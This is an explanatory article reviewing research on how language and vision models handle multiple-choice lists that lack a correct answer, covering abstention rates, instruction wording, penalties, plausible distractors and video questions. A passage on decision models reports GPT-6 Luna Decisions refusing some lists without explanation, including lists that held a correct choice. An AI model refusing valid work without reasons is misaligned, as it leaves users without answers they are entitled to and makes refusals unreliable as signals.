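Models' accuracy on complete lists poorly predicted how often they would choose a wrong option when the correct one was missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash were about equally accurate on complete lists, but Claude Sonnet 5 made this error about twice as often. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did slightly better than GPT-5 on the incomplete lists, although only 77 percent of its responses to them were complete and readable enough to count.

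The restriction to reliably solved questions matters because a model that can't solve a problem can't tell that the answer is missing. GPT-5 averaged 98.3 percent over three runs, so it must have answered at least 94.9 percent of the questions correctly every time. When the answer was missing, it chose a wrong option on 10.2 percent of those questions, which accounts for more than four fifths of its wrong choices. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 5, so both models made most of their errors on questions they could reliably answer when the correct option was listed.

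The researchers ran GPT-5, released in August 2025, at a low reasoning setting. Newer models, or GPT-5 at a higher reasoning setting, may do better.

The results were worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini was right 94.0 percent of the time when the answer was listed, but abstained only 53.5 percent of the time when it wasn't. Even on questions it had reliably solved, it chose a wrong option 42.2 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B abstained 59.7 percent of the time. Kim and Jung warn against a direct comparison with mathematics, because they tested only two models on these questions, which had only four options to begin with. Answers in other subjects are also less clear-cut, so a remaining option may be partly right.

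### Instructions matter more than penalties

Kim and Jung also varied the instructions for six of the models. One version gave only the scoring rule and told the model to maximize its expected score. Another told it to abstain if unsure, and the third, the original, told it to abstain if no option was correct. The table shows how often four of the models chose a wrong option on questions they had reliably solved.

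| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling the models to abstain if unsure helped little and sometimes made results worse. Telling them that every option might be wrong reduced errors for all six models. This is possibly because a model may have high confidence about which label is closest even when no label is right, so an instruction to abstain if unsure may not trigger abstention.

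Changing the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 13.1, 12.8 and 13.2 percent of the time. The penalty should matter to a model that is guessing. If an option has probability q of being right and the penalty is c, choosing it pays off on average when

4q − c(1 − q) > 0, or q > c / (4 + c)

With a penalty of 0.5, an option is worth choosing if it is at least 11 percent likely to be right, and with a penalty of 2, if it is at least 33 percent likely. If many of the errors had been deliberate guesses with a chance of being right between these two figures, the larger penalty would have prevented them. It didn't, so the models either were confident in the wrong option or made little use of the scoring rule, and the test can't show which.

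### Plausible wrong options

Models are much less likely to notice that the right answer is missing when the other options are plausible. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models on photographs of birds and dogs, each with four descriptions, then replaced the correct description with "none of the above". When the wrong descriptions came from unrelated categories, two models chose "none of the above" almost every time. When the wrong descriptions were of similar breeds or species, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for only 3.2 percent of the birds and 3.8 percent of the dogs, and InternVL2.5-8B for 17.7 and 33.5 percent.

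A model could pass this test by always answering "none of the above", so the researchers also added that option to lists that still contained the correct description. InternVL's accuracy on birds fell from 61.4 to 55.7 percent. On blurred photographs it fell to 2.3 percent in one test, because the model chose "none of the above" for nearly everything. The blur may have justified some caution, but the result shows that a high rejection rate doesn't by itself mean that a model has checked the options.

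Plausibility also matters for decision models, a recent type of model that returns a probability for each item on a list instead of writing an answer. The probabilities sum to one, as in the food app. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of these models (Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) in October 2026. The tasks were to select software tools for a request, passages that help answer a question, and articles of a human rights convention that a case violates. Munot removed every correct choice and added "none of the above". The table shows how often each model chose it.

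| Wrong choices on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Unrelated passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages about similar topics | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Legal articles | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Some errors on the legal cases could be wrong legal judgments rather than failures to consider that no article applies. To answer correctly, a model has to decide that the facts of a case show no violation of any of the ten articles, which may be a hard legal question.

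When the legal lists had no "none of the above" option, the models' average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.87, although an even split over ten articles would give each one 0.10. Jev and Liquid d1 answered every list. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer 46 percent of the lists of unrelated choices, compared with about 4 percent of most other kinds of list, so it may detect some unsuitable lists. But it gives no reason when it refuses, and it also refused some lists that contained a correct choice, so a developer can't treat a refusal as a reliable "none of these".

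### Questions about videos

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from multiple-choice questions about videos. They either listed "none of the above" as an option, told the model it could answer "none", or gave no hint. The table shows the results for three commercial models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
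|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the answer listed | 72.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Noticed, "none" as an option | 60.6% | 31.0% | 27.5% |
| Noticed, "none" in the instructions | 52.6% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Noticed, no hint | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Without a hint, hardly any model ever flagged a missing answer. Even with a hint, most openly available models did worse than these. On questions about the order and timing of events, nearly all of the open models detected even fewer missing answers. The researchers found that the wrong options on these questions were closer in meaning to the correct answer, which may explain the difference.

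Showing the models more of a video made them more accurate when the right answer was listed but less likely to detect when it was missing. With "none" in the instructions, Gemma3-12B detected 24.5 percent of missing answers when given 8 frames and 18.4 percent when given 16. Repeating the last of the 8 frames eight times lowered the share only to 23.3 percent, so most of the drop came from the new images rather than the longer input. The researchers suggest that extra detail gives a model more evidence to match with one of the options.

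Asking a model to check each option against the video helped more than any other method tested. With "none of the above" on the list, Qwen3-VL went from detecting 17.4 percent of missing answers to detecting 48.2 percent. But its accuracy on lists that included the right answer fell from 67.0 to 63.9 percent, and its average response grew from about 8 to 1,057 tokens (words or pieces of words), making each answer slower and more expensive. Even when asked to check each option, it noticed only 4.4 percent of missing answers if it had no hint that the right answer might be missing.

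### Do models choose wrong options because they don't know the answer?

Lack of knowledge explains some of these errors. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to detect that the right answer was missing if they had answered the question correctly before. A model that can't distinguish two species of bird also can't detect that the right one is missing. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 made most of their errors on questions they had reliably solved.

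A model can reliably choose the right option without quite knowing the answer. It may make a small mistake in a calculation and still pick the right option because it is the closest to its result, or it may eliminate the others. When the right option is removed, the same methods lead to a wrong one. Checking a model's working is a better test of what it knows.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, did this by hand for 300 school mathematics problems. "Something else" was the right option for every problem. The table compares how often each model chose it with how often every step in its working was correct.

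| Model (late 2024) | Chose "something else" | Correct working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.0% | 54.0% |

The three weaker models often worked out the right answer and then failed to choose "something else". Sometimes they kept recalculating until the result matched an option on the list. This is strong evidence that ignorance of the right answer is not the only cause of the failure, at least for those models.

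GPT-4o's figure of 97.7 percent has the opposite problem. GPT-4o chose "something else" more often than it solved the problem, because it also made that choice when it reached a wrong result that matched none of the options. On a set of logic puzzles, it chose "something else" 83.7 percent of the time, but its working was correct in only 41.8 percent of cases. A high score on a no-valid-option test can therefore reflect mistakes as well as good judgment.

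A model can also choose the wrong option from a list after answering the same question correctly without one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a test in which five models first answered questions without options. On the 1,529 questions they got right, they then picked the correct option from a list only 52 percent of the time, and almost all their errors were names more popular than the right one. In another test, where "none of the above" was correct, Qwen2.5-7B chose it in 3.2 percent of cases.

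### Instructions and the habits of test-takers

Models may also choose a wrong option because they take the request literally. Asking which of four options is correct implies that one of them is, and a model trained to follow instructions may accept that. The large effect of mentioning "none" supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training models to follow instructions made them less likely to reject a list of wrong options. But people objected to 93 percent of the faulty story questions without any hint, so a request to choose doesn't necessarily prevent an objection. GPT-5 also still chose wrong options when clearly instructed to abstain if none was correct. If it had recognized the problem, following that instruction would have led it to abstain.

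A third explanation is that models learn to treat one of the options as correct. Nearly all the multiple-choice questions used to train and test them have a correct option, and most scoring gives no credit for answering that none is right. A model could learn from this that a result missing from the list is probably an error in its own arithmetic.

Suppose a model miscalculates 5 percent of the time, its wrong results never match an option, and 1 percent of lists lack the correct answer. Out of 10,000 questions, its result will be missing from the list 100 times because the list lacks the correct answer and 495 times because the model miscalculated. The list lacks the correct answer in only 17 percent of these cases, so it is sensible for the model to look for an error in its calculation. If half of all lists lacked the correct answer, the numbers would be 5,000 and 250, and the share would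 rise to 95 percent.

This would explain why weaker models recalculate until they reach a listed answer, and why telling models that every option may be wrong helps so much, since it makes a faulty list seem more likely. It would also mean that a language model learns the closed-world assumption from experience, whereas softmax builds it into a classifier's arithmetic. An instruction can weaken a learned assumption, but the results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that some of it remains.

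Wang and colleagues suggest that training on multiple-choice tasks causes the forced choices they observed. The evidence is indirect, because they did not train a model on lists without a correct answer to see whether it would learn to reject every option.
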